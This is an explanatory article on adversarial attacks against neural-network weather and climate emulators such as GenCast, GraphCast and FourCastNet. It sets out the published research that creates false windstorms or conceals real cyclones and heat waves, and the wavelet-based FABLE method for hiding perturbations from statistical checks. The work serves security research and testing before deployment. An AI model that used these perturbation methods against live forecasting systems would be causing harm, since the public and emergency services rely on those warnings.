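# Adversarial attacks on neural-network weather and climate emulators: threat models and security testing before deployment

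## What are neural-network weather and climate emulators, and what is an adversarial attack on one?

A neural-network weather emulator is a program that forecasts the weather using patterns learned from decades of past weather. Older, physics-based models compute the forecast from equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, a method called numerical weather prediction. In the last few years, emulators have begun to match or beat physics-based models, and they run in minutes on one computer, whereas the older models need a supercomputer. Several weather services now run emulators every day.

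An adversarial attack on an emulator is a very small, deliberate change to its data, calculated to produce a large error in the forecast. The altered data look normal because they differ from the true data by no more than everyday measurement error, but the forecast may show a hurricane that is not coming. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found that changes invisible to a person could make a network misidentify a picture. All known attacks on weather emulators are computer experiments. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme, knew of no instance outside theoretical settings.

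### From observation to warning

Following one forecast through a weather service, starting with the instruments, shows where such an attack could enter. Weather balloons carry radiosondes, small sensor packages that measure temperature, pressure and humidity at different heights (Berg, 2026, *How scientists measure the atmosphere*). Land stations, sea buoys, ships and aircraft also take readings. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) reports that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that enter a forecast. A satellite in polar orbit scans the whole surface of the Earth about every 12 hours, while a geostationary one views the same large area almost continuously.

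Weather services then apply quality control, using two main sorts of hand-written rules. A reading should agree with its neighbours in space and time, and it should lie within a reasonable range of the best available estimate. Meteorologists designed these rules to catch natural noise and error, such as a faulty thermometer, not an opponent who knows the rules and follows them.

The surviving observations still leave gaps, rarely fall on the points of a regular grid, and contradict one another. Data assimilation turns them into one consistent estimate of the atmosphere by merging them with a recent short forecast, which fills the gaps with what earlier observations imply. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose forecasts many countries use, reports that it combines a short forecast with about 60 million quality-controlled observations.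 Its method is called four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, and the fourth dimension is time. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) outlines the method.

The principle is easiest to see with a single number. Let b be the temperature in the short forecast, y the temperature that a thermometer shows, and x the estimate to be found. The computer looks for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

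J(x) = (x − b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_o²

The two σ² terms are the error variances the service expects in the short forecast and in the observation. If the short forecast gives 16 °C, the thermometer reads 20 °C and the two variances are equal, the estimate is 18 °C. If the thermometer's error variance is three times the forecast's, the estimate is 17 °C. The real calculation combines millions of values together, so one observation also shifts the estimate at neighbouring points and in other variables. The difference between the short forecast and the final estimate is the background error. It is never zero, and its usual size is a natural measure of how large a false change could be without standing out.

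This process produces the initial state, or analysis, a grid of numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights. On the one-degree grid that Imgrund and colleagues used, a single state has 65,160 grid points and more than five million values. The forecast model, whether physics-based or neural, starts from these numbers and gets no other information from that day's measurements.

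Before a model's output becomes a public forecast, post-processing corrects known errors and adapts it to particular places and users, and then a meteorologist reviews it. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, describes the meteorologist's role as validating model output, assessing uncertainty and giving clear guidance, and expects it to remain indispensable. Each state is responsible for its own official warnings, so a national service issues them even when the model belongs to someone else.

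### How an emulator steps forward

Most weather emulators learn from about forty years of ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of past weather. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the next. A program then compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. Many developers then fine-tune the network with a shorter round of training on a weather service's current analyses. ECMWF produced ERA5 with the 2016 version of its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a physics-based model, so emulators learn largely from physics-based reconstructions of the weather.

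One trained step covers only a few hours. For a longer forecast the emulator takes its own output as the next input. Writing X(t) for the state at time t, f for the network and a hat for a predicted state, a model that uses the two latest states runs like this:

X̂(t+1) = f( X(t), X(t−1) )

X̂(t+2) = f( X̂(t+1), X(t) )

and so on. From the third step, no measured state is left among the inputs. GraphCast, with a step of six hours, needs eight rounds to reach two days ahead, and GenCast, with a step of 12 hours, needs four. Any error in the initial state goes through the network again at each round, where it can fade or grow.

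Four emulators recur in research on attacks. Nvidia's FourCastNet was among the first to forecast global weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked points on a mesh around the Earth. GenCast, which the same company released in December 2024, produces many possible forecasts instead of one. ECMWF's emulator, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has a graph neural network at each end and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in between (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*).

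Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, trace a common weakness of the early models to their training. Developers trained them to minimise mean squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, forecasting a sharp storm on the wrong side incurs a large error. The forecast with the lowest expected error therefore shows something that will not happen, a weak storm spread across both tracks.

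GenCast avoids the smear with diffusion, a technique from image generators. In training, developers take the true next state of the atmosphere, add random noise, and have the network recover the clean state with the help of the two states before it. They repeat this at many noise levels, from faint to overwhelming. To make a forecast, the program starts from pure noise in the shape of a weather state and cleans it in stages. Imgrund and colleagues write one stage as

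Z(i+1) = d( X(t−1), X(t), Z(i), σ(i), σ(i+1) )

where Z(i) is the current estimate of the next weather state, d is the denoising network, and σ(i) and σ(i+1) are the noise levels before and after the stage. At high noise levels the network can alter the forecast substantially, while at low ones it makes only minor changes. After 40 stages the result is one sharp, plausible state for 12 hours later, and the whole procedure begins again for the next 12 hours.

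The forecast depends partly on the noise given to the model. Running the model again from the same initial state with new noise produces another plausible forecast, perhaps with a storm slightly further north. A set of such forecasts is called an ensemble. GenCast's standard ensemble has 50 members, so if ten of them predict a storm over a city, the forecast probability of a storm there is 20%.

Diffusion is one of several ways to produce an ensemble. ECMWF's AIFS ENS adds noise inside the network, so it needs one pass per forecast step, while GenCast needs dozens. The members of AIFS ENS also start from slightly different initial states. Its developers trained it with a score that compares the ensemble's spread with what actually happened, which removes the incentive to produce blurry forecasts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says it forms its 31 members from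 several copies of the network saved during training. Random noise makes an attack harder, because a change that produces a false storm with one draw of noise may fail with the next. The change has to work across most draws to shift the ensemble.

Emulators can also react to harmless differences in their input when nobody is attacking them. In a test at ECMWF in early 2026, before an upgrade of the IFS, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*) started several emulators from the new version's analyses over a two-month period. The physics-based model improved, and by its standard the new analyses were better. FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather stayed about as accurate as before, but the average scores of GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS became modestly worse, and GraphCast turned colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Only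 these three had a fine-tuning stage, which had fitted them closely to the old analyses.

### Climate emulators

A climate emulator also uses its own output as the input for the next step, but it runs for years or decades. It should reproduce averages, variability and the frequency of extremes, rather than the weather on a given day, and respond correctly when conditions change, such as when the ocean warms. ACE, an atmosphere emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, and Samudra, an ocean emulator, are well-known examples.

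The emulators have so far fallen short of that second demand. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a review on the climate scientists' site RealClimate, Gavin (2026) credits them with good results in limited situations, but also describes a benchmark of atmospheric emulators trained on ERA5. When its organisers raised ocean temperatures uniformly, the emulators gave widely different and mostly unreliable answers. Gavin attributes this to their learning correlations and no physics. Because each day in the ERA5 record usually resembles the one before, an emulator may predict little change where a physics-based model would warm up. None of the emulators is yet sensitive to carbon dioxide, and Gavin does not count them as real climate models.

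### Who runs emulators in late 2026

ECMWF's AIFS has been part of its regular forecasting service since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025, to run "side by side" with the physics-based IFS (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It does not aim to replace physics-based modelling, according to its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026).

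The AIFS and the IFS run side by side but are not fully independent. According to ECMWF's description of the upgrade, the current AIFS ensemble takes its initial state from the IFS. A false observation that survived quality control and assimilation would therefore reach both models, though they might respond differently.

In the United States, NOAA put three systems into operation in December 2025: a single-forecast emulator (AIGFS), an ensemble of emulator forecasts (AIGEFS) and a hybrid (HGEFS) that pools this ensemble with the physics-based one. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes AIGFS as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System, made by fine-tuning GraphCast. According to NOAA figures reported by TechSpot, a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based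 system. In initial tests, the hybrid did better than either ensemble alone (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). NOAA is still investing in physics-based models, and in November 2026 it introduced a new one for North America that updates hourly (CIRES, *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut*, 2026).

Germany's weather service, DWD, launched forecasts from its emulator, AICON, on 2 March 2026 (*Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) runs a physics-based model but nudges its large-scale patterns toward the forecast from an emulator, GEML. Because GEML smooths out fine detail, the physics-based model still determines the smaller patterns, which matter for heavy rain and severe storms. An error in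 GEML's large-scale forecast could therefore pass into the physics-based one. The Met Office still relies on a physics-based model and is developing an emulator, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. Meteorological Technology International describes FastNet as not yet operational.

None of these services has switched off its physics-based model. Companies' forecasts, however, can reach the public without a national forecaster in between. Google's WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, feeds Google Search, Maps and the Gemini app, although Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) refers readers to national services for official warnings. WeatherNext 3 takes live satellite images as well as ECMWF's analysis. Imgrund and colleagues called GenCast the leading system when they attacked it, which was fair in early 2025, but Google's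 list of earlier versions now places it two generations back, behind WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3, both of which have a different design.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let X be the initial state, f the complete forecast up to the time of interest, and Y the false forecast that the attacker wants. The adversarial perturbation is a grid of small changes, δ, which the attacker adds to X. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

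minimise D( f(X + δ), Y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D measures how far the forecast is from the chosen target, and can be restricted to, for example, the wind over one city on one afternoon. The second part keeps the change small by limiting the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, to the perturbation budget ε, the most that the attacker allows. Studies measure size differently. Some limit the largest change to any single value, whereas Imgrund and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the changes in each variable and require those changes to average zero.

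Trial and error is impractical with millions of input values to alter, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives how much a slight rise in each value would raise or lower D, the distance to the target. Because a neural network is differentiable, a computer can calculate the gradient by working backward from the output through every operation. Developers use the same procedure in training to adjust the network's parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input data. The attack program runs the forecast, measures D, computes the gradient, changes every input value slightly in the direction that reduces D, and scales the changes back if they exceed the budget. It typically repeats this cycle some dozens of times.

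Input changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in a forecast. Suppose the forecast wind at one place were a linear function of five million input values, each with the same small weight w. Random errors of size ε in all of them would mostly cancel, and their combined effect would typically be about 2,200 × wε, since 2,200 is roughly the square root of five million. If an attacker instead chose the sign of each error to raise the wind, errors of the same size would have a combined effect of 5,000,000 × wε, more than 2,000 times as much. Real emulators are not linear and their inputs differ greatly in influence, so the factor is only an illustration. But this is why a model can be accurate despite ordinary measurement error and still fail when the errors are chosen deliberately.

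Physics-based models have gradients too. Meteorologists have long used adjoint models, programs that trace sensitivities backward through a forecast, for data assimilation. Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge this but judge that cost and time make an attack on a physics-based model unfeasible. They report no experiment to support that judgement, so a safer claim is that an emulator's gradient takes much less computation and effort to obtain than a physics-based model's.

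The formula also places the attack at a particular point in the chain. Since X is the initial state, δ enters after quality control and data assimilation have done their work. Somebody who controlled an instrument could alter only observations, which assimilation would then blend with millions of others. (ECMWF is testing a prototype that forecasts straight from observations, without this blending.)

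### Kinds of attack

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a model already in use. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, perhaps so that the model later misses a certain type of storm. Mahendran and colleagues consider poisoning less practical than evasion for weather. An attacker would need access to the training data, the effect would appear only in future models, and ERA5 is so well documented that changes would be easy to detect. They consider poisoning somewhat more relevant to systems that retrain continuously on new data.

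Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack only has to make the forecast wrong, so the attacker maximises the distance from the correct forecast. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular false forecast, as in the formula above. Hiding a real storm is a targeted attack, with calm weather as the target. Most of the harms people worry about, such as a needless evacuation or a missing warning, require a particular error at a particular place and time.

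Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's full design and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs and must infer useful changes from many trials. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this type of attack, would take 500 days against a live system that makes one forecast every 12 hours.

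White-box access is easier to get in weather forecasting than in most fields, because developers publish their models. ECMWF does so regularly, and Google DeepMind released its cyclone model openly in August 2026 (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). Grey-box access, or partial knowledge, lies between the two extremes. Someone who had GraphCast's published parameters, but not those NOAA obtained by training it further, would have grey-box access to NOAA's version.

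## How were forecasts of Google's GenCast model manipulated?

Imgrund and colleagues, three computer scientists in Berlin, carried out what they describe as the first attack on AI-based weather forecasting. They had white-box access to GenCast, whose parameters Google publishes, and changed only the weather data that enter the model. Earlier attacks on wind and solar power forecasts each pursued one goal in one region, and they assumed an attacker who could change the forecast itself or the records of past power generation. Imgrund and colleagues posted a preprint in April 2025 and presented the final paper that October in Taipei at CCS, a computer security conference.

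Imgrund and colleagues made the changes directly on the grid and did not simulate the earlier stages. GenCast reads two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, so the perturbation has two parts and the attacker has more than ten million numbers to adjust. Someone attacking a live forecast would not yet have those two states when computing the perturbation. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a forecast of them instead, but do not report how much this would weaken the attack.

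### Forty random steps

An attacker needs the gradient of the complete forecast, which takes an unusually large amount of computation for GenCast. Imgrund and colleagues count 40 denoising steps for each 12 hours of forecast. Google's original paper, *GenCast* (2023), gives a slightly different figure of 39 network runs, two in each of the first 19 steps and one in the 20th. A two-day forecast chains four of these procedures together, for a total of 156 runs. To compute the gradient, a computer would have to store or recompute the intermediate results of every run, and do so again for each small improvement to the perturbation.

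GenCast's developers avoided the same heavy computation during training by working on one denoising step at a time. They picked a noise level at random and had the network remove all the noise in a single pass. People who attack image generators had already borrowed this shortcut to make the gradient practical to compute.

The shortcut works poorly on GenCast because the effect of a single pass varies greatly with the noise level and the random noise drawn. The gradient therefore varies widely between attempts, and a perturbation based on it may fail when GenCast runs in full.

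Imgrund and colleagues replaced the single pass with a short chain. Their program divides the range of noise levels into intervals that do not overlap, draws one level from each, and denoises from the highest level down to zero. In their experiments the chain had two passes:

Z(1) = d( X(t−1), X(t), Z(0), σ(0), σ(1) )

Z(2) = d( X(t−1), X(t), Z(1), σ(1), 0 )

As before, d is the denoising network. The input states X(t−1) and X(t) already contain the perturbation. Z(0) is random noise, σ(0) is a noise level from the noisier half of the range, and σ(1) is one from the cleaner half. Each estimate therefore includes a pass at high noise, which can reshape the forecast, and a pass at low noise, which can only refine it. Z(2) is the estimate of the weather 12 hours later and becomes an input to the next step. A two-day forecast now takes eight runs of the network instead of 156, few enough for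 a computer to work backward through.

The attack program starts with a perturbation of zero and runs the usual cycle of forecast, gradient and adjustment 50 times. It draws new noise levels and new noise in each cycle, so it gradually settles on a perturbation that works for many draws. It also blends each gradient into a running average of the earlier ones, a technique called momentum, so that no single draw determines the direction of the adjustment. The adjustments start large and shrink along a cosine curve.

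### Specifying the false forecast

Imgrund and colleagues build the number that the program tries to reduce, A, from two parts:

A(X) = V( S(X) )

S selects a region of the forecast X, and V turns the weather in that region into one value. An attacker can change S and V separately to target any place and any variable that GenCast forecasts.

Their worked example is a false windstorm over London. S selects the grid points between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east, which on a one-degree grid makes six points. V is then

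V = − min √(u² + v²)

where u is the eastward wind at a point, v is the northward wind, and the minimum runs over the six points. The square root gives the wind speed. The minus sign is there because the program always reduces A, and reducing the negative of the wind speed raises the wind.

Because V depends only on the minimum wind speed, the program produces strong wind over the whole area rather than a spike at one point. If the forecast speeds at the six points are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres per second, V is −4, and raising the strongest wind from 9 to 30 would leave it unchanged. The program has to raise the lowest speed, then whichever speed is lowest after that.

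### Keeping the perturbation within limits

At the end of each cycle the program checks every variable separately. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the changes across the globe, and replaces each change δ with

(δ − μ) × min(ε, σ) / σ

where ε is the budget for that variable. Suppose the changes to temperature average +0.02 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.04 °C, and the budget is 0.01 °C. The program subtracts 0.02 °C from every change and divides what remains by four. The perturbation then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the budget.

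Imgrund and colleagues restricted the attacker to changes that average zero, reasoning that someone who influences only part of the data should not be able to shift a global average. The rule also limits the typical size of the changes but not the largest one, so a perturbation could leave most of the globe almost untouched and make much bigger changes in a few places.

To choose ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, the researchers estimated how much noise the initial state normally contains. They made many single-step, 12-hour forecasts with GenCast, subtracted the matching ERA5 states, and used the differences as their estimate of the background error. They then let the perturbation increase this noise by at most 0.25%, which they considered less than the influence of one polar-orbiting satellite. The percentages in their results refer to added noise, not the share of grid points changed,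 since the perturbation may change every point.

### False extremes over 100 cities

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and assigned each a random date in 2022. They ran separate attacks to increase the forecast wind speed at 10 metres above the ground, temperature at 2 metres, and 12-hour rainfall, each at a single grid point. They altered ERA5 states from two days before the target date, on a one-degree grid (about 111 km between points from north to south). They tested budgets from 0.02% to 0.25%, in logarithmic steps.

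Each attack was judged by the median of a five-member GenCast ensemble, so at least three of the five forecasts had to change by at least the reported amount. This guards against mistaking random noise in one or two forecasts for a successful attack, although GenCast ensembles usually have 50 members.

Their threshold for extreme weather is stricter than the top 1% of measurements, although the paper also describes it that way. From the ERA5 record, they calculated the normal value for each place and day of the year, then found each year's largest departure from normal. They took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima at each place, a level that a typical place would exceed about once a century. They then averaged it over the globe, so the same threshold applies to a desert city and a monsoon city. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto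 and Kera, 2026) calculates the same threshold for rain as 0.06668. In metres, the unit ERA5 uses for rain, that is about 67 mm in 12 hours.

The attack reached these thresholds well within the budget. On average, wind and temperature needed about 0.08% of added noise, and rain needed less than 0.05%. At the full 0.25%, the average increases were:

- 30.7 metres per second of wind, or 111 km/h
- 24.6 °C of temperature
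- 221 mm of rain in 12 hours, more than three times the threshold

Imgrund and colleagues compare the 111 km/h increase in forecast wind speed to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Category 1 starts slightly higher, at 119 km/h, but the increase comes on top of the wind GenCast was already forecasting.

The largest changes show how much control the attacker has over the model, but a forecaster who saw a temperature 25 °C above the previous forecast would probably suspect a fault. A change that only just crosses the threshold would be easier to believe, and it needs a third of the noise or less.

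### What made the attack work

Imgrund and colleagues ran two existing attacks on the same targets for comparison. AdvDM (2023) alters pictures so that image generators cannot imitate a painter's style. DP-Attacker (2024) disrupts diffusion models that control robots, which are closer to weather forecasting models because they also produce a sequence of steps. Both attacks use the shortcut with a single noise level.

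Neither older attack could produce extreme wind or rain within the 0.25% budget, and only DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold. The gap between them and the new method widened as the budget grew, especially for rain. To reach their targets, the older attacks would also need so much more noise that a statistical test would detect them far more often.

The team then removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. They did this on 200 of their 1,500 combinations of targets and expressed each result as a share of the change the full attack produced.

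| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without momentum and shrinking moves | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| With one noise level instead of the chain | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either improvement | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

The chain of noise levels contributes most to the attack's effect on all three variables. The other refinements add little for wind and temperature, but they matter for rain, where an attack without the chain or the refinements achieves less than a fifth of the full effect. Rain is the easiest of the three to fake, yet someone who tested GenCast only with the older methods would have concluded that it resists false rainstorms. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

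Location made a smaller difference. Cities farther from the equator needed more noise on average, a statistically significant (p < 0.05) but modest trend. Averaged across the three variables, the noise needed was below the full budget even in the most resistant places. Imgrund and colleagues suspect the trend arises because the grid's lines of longitude converge toward the poles, which places points closer together there than near the equator. They suggest using an evenly spaced mesh, as GenCast already does internally, but do not expect it to remove the vulnerability.

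They did not test that explanation, and there are others. Rain needs the least noise of the three variables, and heavy rain is more common in the tropics, so rain alone might produce much of the trend. An average over all three variables cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Hiding three real disasters

Imgrund and colleagues also tested whether the attack could hide dangerous weather, since a missed warning can lead to deaths and not only the wasted money and lost trust of a false alarm. They used three historical events that GenCast forecasts correctly from unaltered data, and perturbed the inputs two and a half days before each event's peak, with the full budget of 0.25%. This time they tried to change the forecast across a region instead of at a single grid point, as in the experiment on cities.

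Cyclone Amphan struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020 and caused widespread flooding. The team altered the data from just before the storm intensified and had the program minimise rain across the area where GenCast had originally predicted it. The new forecast had no rain there. In the 12-hourly maps leading up to it, the cyclone drops its rain over the ocean and weakens before reaching land. A forecaster who stepped through these maps to check a surprising result would find an ordinary explanation for the missing storm. The team judged the sequence plausible but did not test whether it obeys the physics of a decaying cyclone.

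**The European heat wave of 2006** set temperature records in many western European countries. The attack minimised the forecast temperature over only the eastern part of the affected area, and the extreme heat also disappeared from neighbouring regions outside the target. The forecast fell to between 5 °C and 10 °C around the North Sea, in the middle of a summer heat wave, because the objective rewarded every further degree of cooling and had no lower limit. This case shows that the attack can erase a heat wave, but not that the altered forecast would be convincing. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead specify a target temperature, such as the seasonal normal, but they do not report trying it.

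Hurricane Katrina crossed Florida in August 2005 and then made its main landfall near New Orleans. The team tried to move the forecast storm, using an objective that favored lower wind at the real landfall site and higher wind at another site they chose. They then traced the storm's path by following the point of lowest sea-level pressure, which marks its eye. The altered path leaves the original one and ends at the chosen site. The objective included only wind, so the shift in pressure means that GenCast moved the whole storm, not only its winds. A forecast like this could be worse than one with no hurricane, because it would send emergency crews to the wrong stretch of coast.

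These cases are much weaker evidence than the experiment on cities. The team picked three famous events rather than a random sample, and the paper gives no success rate for concealment. Each case also concerns a forecast from only one starting time. A weather service would issue several more forecasts before the event, so an attacker would have to keep altering the data until it was too late for people to prepare.

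### Google's response and later tests

Imgrund and colleagues state that they had begun responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a security flaw to the people who can fix it, with GenCast's developers. They hoped to work with the developers on countermeasures. Google does not appear to have replied in public, so it is unclear whether it accepted the findings or changed anything because of them. Imgrund and colleagues also argue for delaying large-scale use of emulators unless weather services can fully trust their data sources.

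Google's current model is WeatherNext 3, not GenCast. The abstract of its technical paper describes hourly forecasts and a 0.1-degree grid for weather near the ground, and does not mention adversarial inputs. The GenCast results come from a model with 12-hour steps and a one-degree grid, so they do not show whether WeatherNext 3 is more or less vulnerable.

Nobody appears to have repeated the main experiment independently. The closest work is a Japanese study by Ueyama and colleagues, who are investigating whether small interventions in the real atmosphere could one day weaken dangerous rain. They designed a method for finding such interventions with GenCast and compared it with the Berlin attack. They took all 219 cases of extreme rain above the 67 mm threshold in the 2022 data and used the attack to remove the rain from the forecasts.

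The researchers changed the set-up to perturb only temperature and wind, in one input state instead of two, and to run the forecast just 12 hours beyond that state. They kept the 50 cycles, the two-pass chain and, by their account, the budget of the original code. The attack cut rain in the target areas by 95% on average, and every grid point that had been above the threshold fell below it. Each attack took about 14 seconds.

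Ueyama and colleagues report a success rate for concealment across a full year of events, which the Berlin paper does not. The rate covers only rain, at a much shorter lead time than the two and a half days of the historical cases.

Their results also cast doubt on how natural the altered forecasts look. In several cases, most clearly in India and Mozambique, the rain vanished without any increase nearby. With their own method, some of it moved to neighbouring areas, as they would expect in a real atmosphere. The attack made its largest changes to temperature and wind high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. It also disturbed the forecast for the rest of the world several times more than their method did. The team has a rival method to promote, but its comparisons cover 219 events, whereas the impression that Cyclone Amphan faded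 plausibly is based on that storm alone.

Ueyama and colleagues then tested the perturbations they had computed for GenCast on GraphCast, which has a different design. In the examples they show, the rain GraphCast forecast also decreased in India and Brazil, but it did not decrease enough in Japan, where a typhoon caused the rain. An attacker without access to a model might therefore succeed by computing perturbations on a similar one, but not reliably.

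Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked GraphCast directly, on a finer, quarter-degree grid. As in the Katrina case, they could steer the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones. But the storms' temperature, wind and pressure changed too gradually from place to place, which made GraphCast's already blurred cyclones even blurrier.

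## What have attacks on other weather models shown?

Researchers have attacked several weather models besides GenCast, partly with methods first used against electricity forecasts. Heinrich and colleagues attacked wind-power forecasts in 2024, and Deng, Galib and colleagues adapted that method for weather models in *FABLE* (2025). According to Deng and colleagues, the attacks on energy forecasts altered weather data over time but ignored the relationships between neighbouring places. A change that breaks those relationships can stand out on a weather map. Much of the later work therefore tries to produce a specific false forecast while keeping the input believable.

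### Spoiling a forecast in a single step

Four months before the GenCast preprint, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked a publicly downloadable trained version of FourCastNet in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* The Berlin team's claim to the first attack on AI-based weather forecasting is therefore true only for targeted attacks, if at all.

Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient only once and moves every input value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the forecast error:

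X′ = X + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the error, and sign(g) is +1 or −1 at each point. They set ε to 0.05, which they describe as a change of roughly 5%. As a control, they added random noise that was also +0.05 or −0.05 at every point, so the two altered inputs differed only in their pattern of signs. The random noise did little harm. The calculated signs raised the forecast error and produced wind patterns that did not exist in the real weather.

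Zhang and colleagues contrast this with classical algorithms, where small changes to the input usually have tolerable effects, but they did not test this by running a physics-based weather model on the same inputs. Their attack was untargeted, so it shows that FourCastNet is fragile but not that an attacker can choose its forecast.

### Hiding the change in fine detail

Targeted attacks usually repeat the sign step many times with a small ε. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so it changes input values that barely affect the target by the same amount as those that affect it strongly. The changes therefore spread over the map. In one example from the FABLE paper, Heinrich's method produced false rain over Iowa but visibly changed the input outside the target region.

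Other traces show up only in statistics. Temperatures at neighbouring points, or on successive days, are normally similar, and scattered changes make them less so. An analyst who measured this similarity could notice the difference even if the map looked normal.

FABLE reduces these traces with a wavelet transform, which splits data into coarse and fine components. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, replaces two neighbouring values a and b with

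coarse = (a + b) / √2

fine = (a − b) / √2

Ignoring scaling, the coarse number is the average of the pair and the fine number is the difference. Suppose two neighbouring points have temperatures of 20 °C and 22 °C. Raising the coarse number could give 21 °C and 23 °C, which warms the whole area. Changing the fine number by the same amount gives 19 °C and 23 °C, so the average is still 21 °C and the large-scale pattern is unchanged.

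FABLE applies this split in time, longitude and latitude, which gives eight components. It then looks for altered components C′ that solve

minimise ‖f(X′) − Y‖ + λ Σ w_k ‖C′_k − C_k‖, subject to |X′ − X| ≤ ε at every point

where X′ is the input rebuilt from the altered components, Y is the false forecast, and C_k is the original component number k. The weights w_k make coarse changes expensive. A component that is fine in all three directions has a weight of 0.2, one that is fine in two has 0.5, and one that is fine in only one has 0.8. The paper is inconsistent about the component that is coarse in every direction. Its discussion of running time says that the attack leaves this component alone, but the published pseudocode changes it too.

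Deng and colleagues support the design with two theorems. One says that if the fine components of the data are smaller in total than the coarse ones, and the attacker may change both by the same maximum amount, then the worst-case disturbance to the correlations over time is no larger for fine changes than for coarse ones. The other assumes that the changes to the fine components are smaller overall and concludes that the altered input is closer to the original. This adds little, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the fact that the Haar transform preserves size.

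#### The tests and their results

The team attacked two fairly small networks. CLCRN, a graph-based model, forecast daily temperature and precipitation at 1,320 grid points in North America, using the NLDAS dataset. It took 12 days of weather as input and predicted the next 12. The other network had FourCastNet's architecture, but the team trained its own version to forecast one variable at a time on a coarse global grid of 2,048 points. It took three days of ERA5 data as input and predicted the next three.

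For each North American test, the program chose one of ten large US cities and a false value for the fifth or sixth forecast day. The false temperature was 9 to 10 °C above or below the original forecast. For precipitation, the false value replaced an ordinary amount with one from the top 5%, or an extreme amount with one from the lowest quarter. There were 4,800 tests for each North American variable and 3,000 for each global one. However, the tests used only 96 different weather inputs for North America and 60 for the globe, so each input was reused many times.

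The comparison included five attacks besides FABLE: the one-step method, Heinrich's, one from road-traffic forecasting, ALA from renewable-energy forecasting, and random noise, where the program tries many random changes and keeps the best. Each cell in the table gives the values for three of the six methods, FABLE, ALA and random noise, in that order. Lower values are better for the attacker. The values are in standardised units, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

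| Forecast variable | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Average change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American temperature | 0.37 / 0.36 / 2.22 | 1.31 / 2.40 / 288 | 0.014 / 0.015 / 0.062 |
| North American precipitation | 69.4 / 63.0 / 69.0 | 60.9 / 147 / 5,143 | 0.045 / 0.126 / 0.927 |
| Global temperature | 3.05 / 0.63 / 37.6 | 21.6 / 14.5 / 6,237 | 0.009 / 0.021 / 0.171 |
| Global solar radiation | 3.87 / 1.52 / 61.7 | 34.1 / 40.4 / 13,700 | 0.002 / 0.005 / 0.154 |

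FABLE made the smallest average change to the input for all four variables. For global temperature, the average change was about 0.2 °C per value, less than half of ALA's. The limit on any single value was 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C for global temperature, so the penalty kept the average small, not the limit. In a separate test on North American temperature, removing the penalty more than doubled the average change and brought the forecast barely any closer to the attacker's target.

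Staying close to the original data made FABLE's attacks less accurate. On global temperature, they missed the target by almost five times as much as ALA's. ALA also caused less error outside the target in the global temperature results, although Deng and colleagues write that FABLE consistently causes less.

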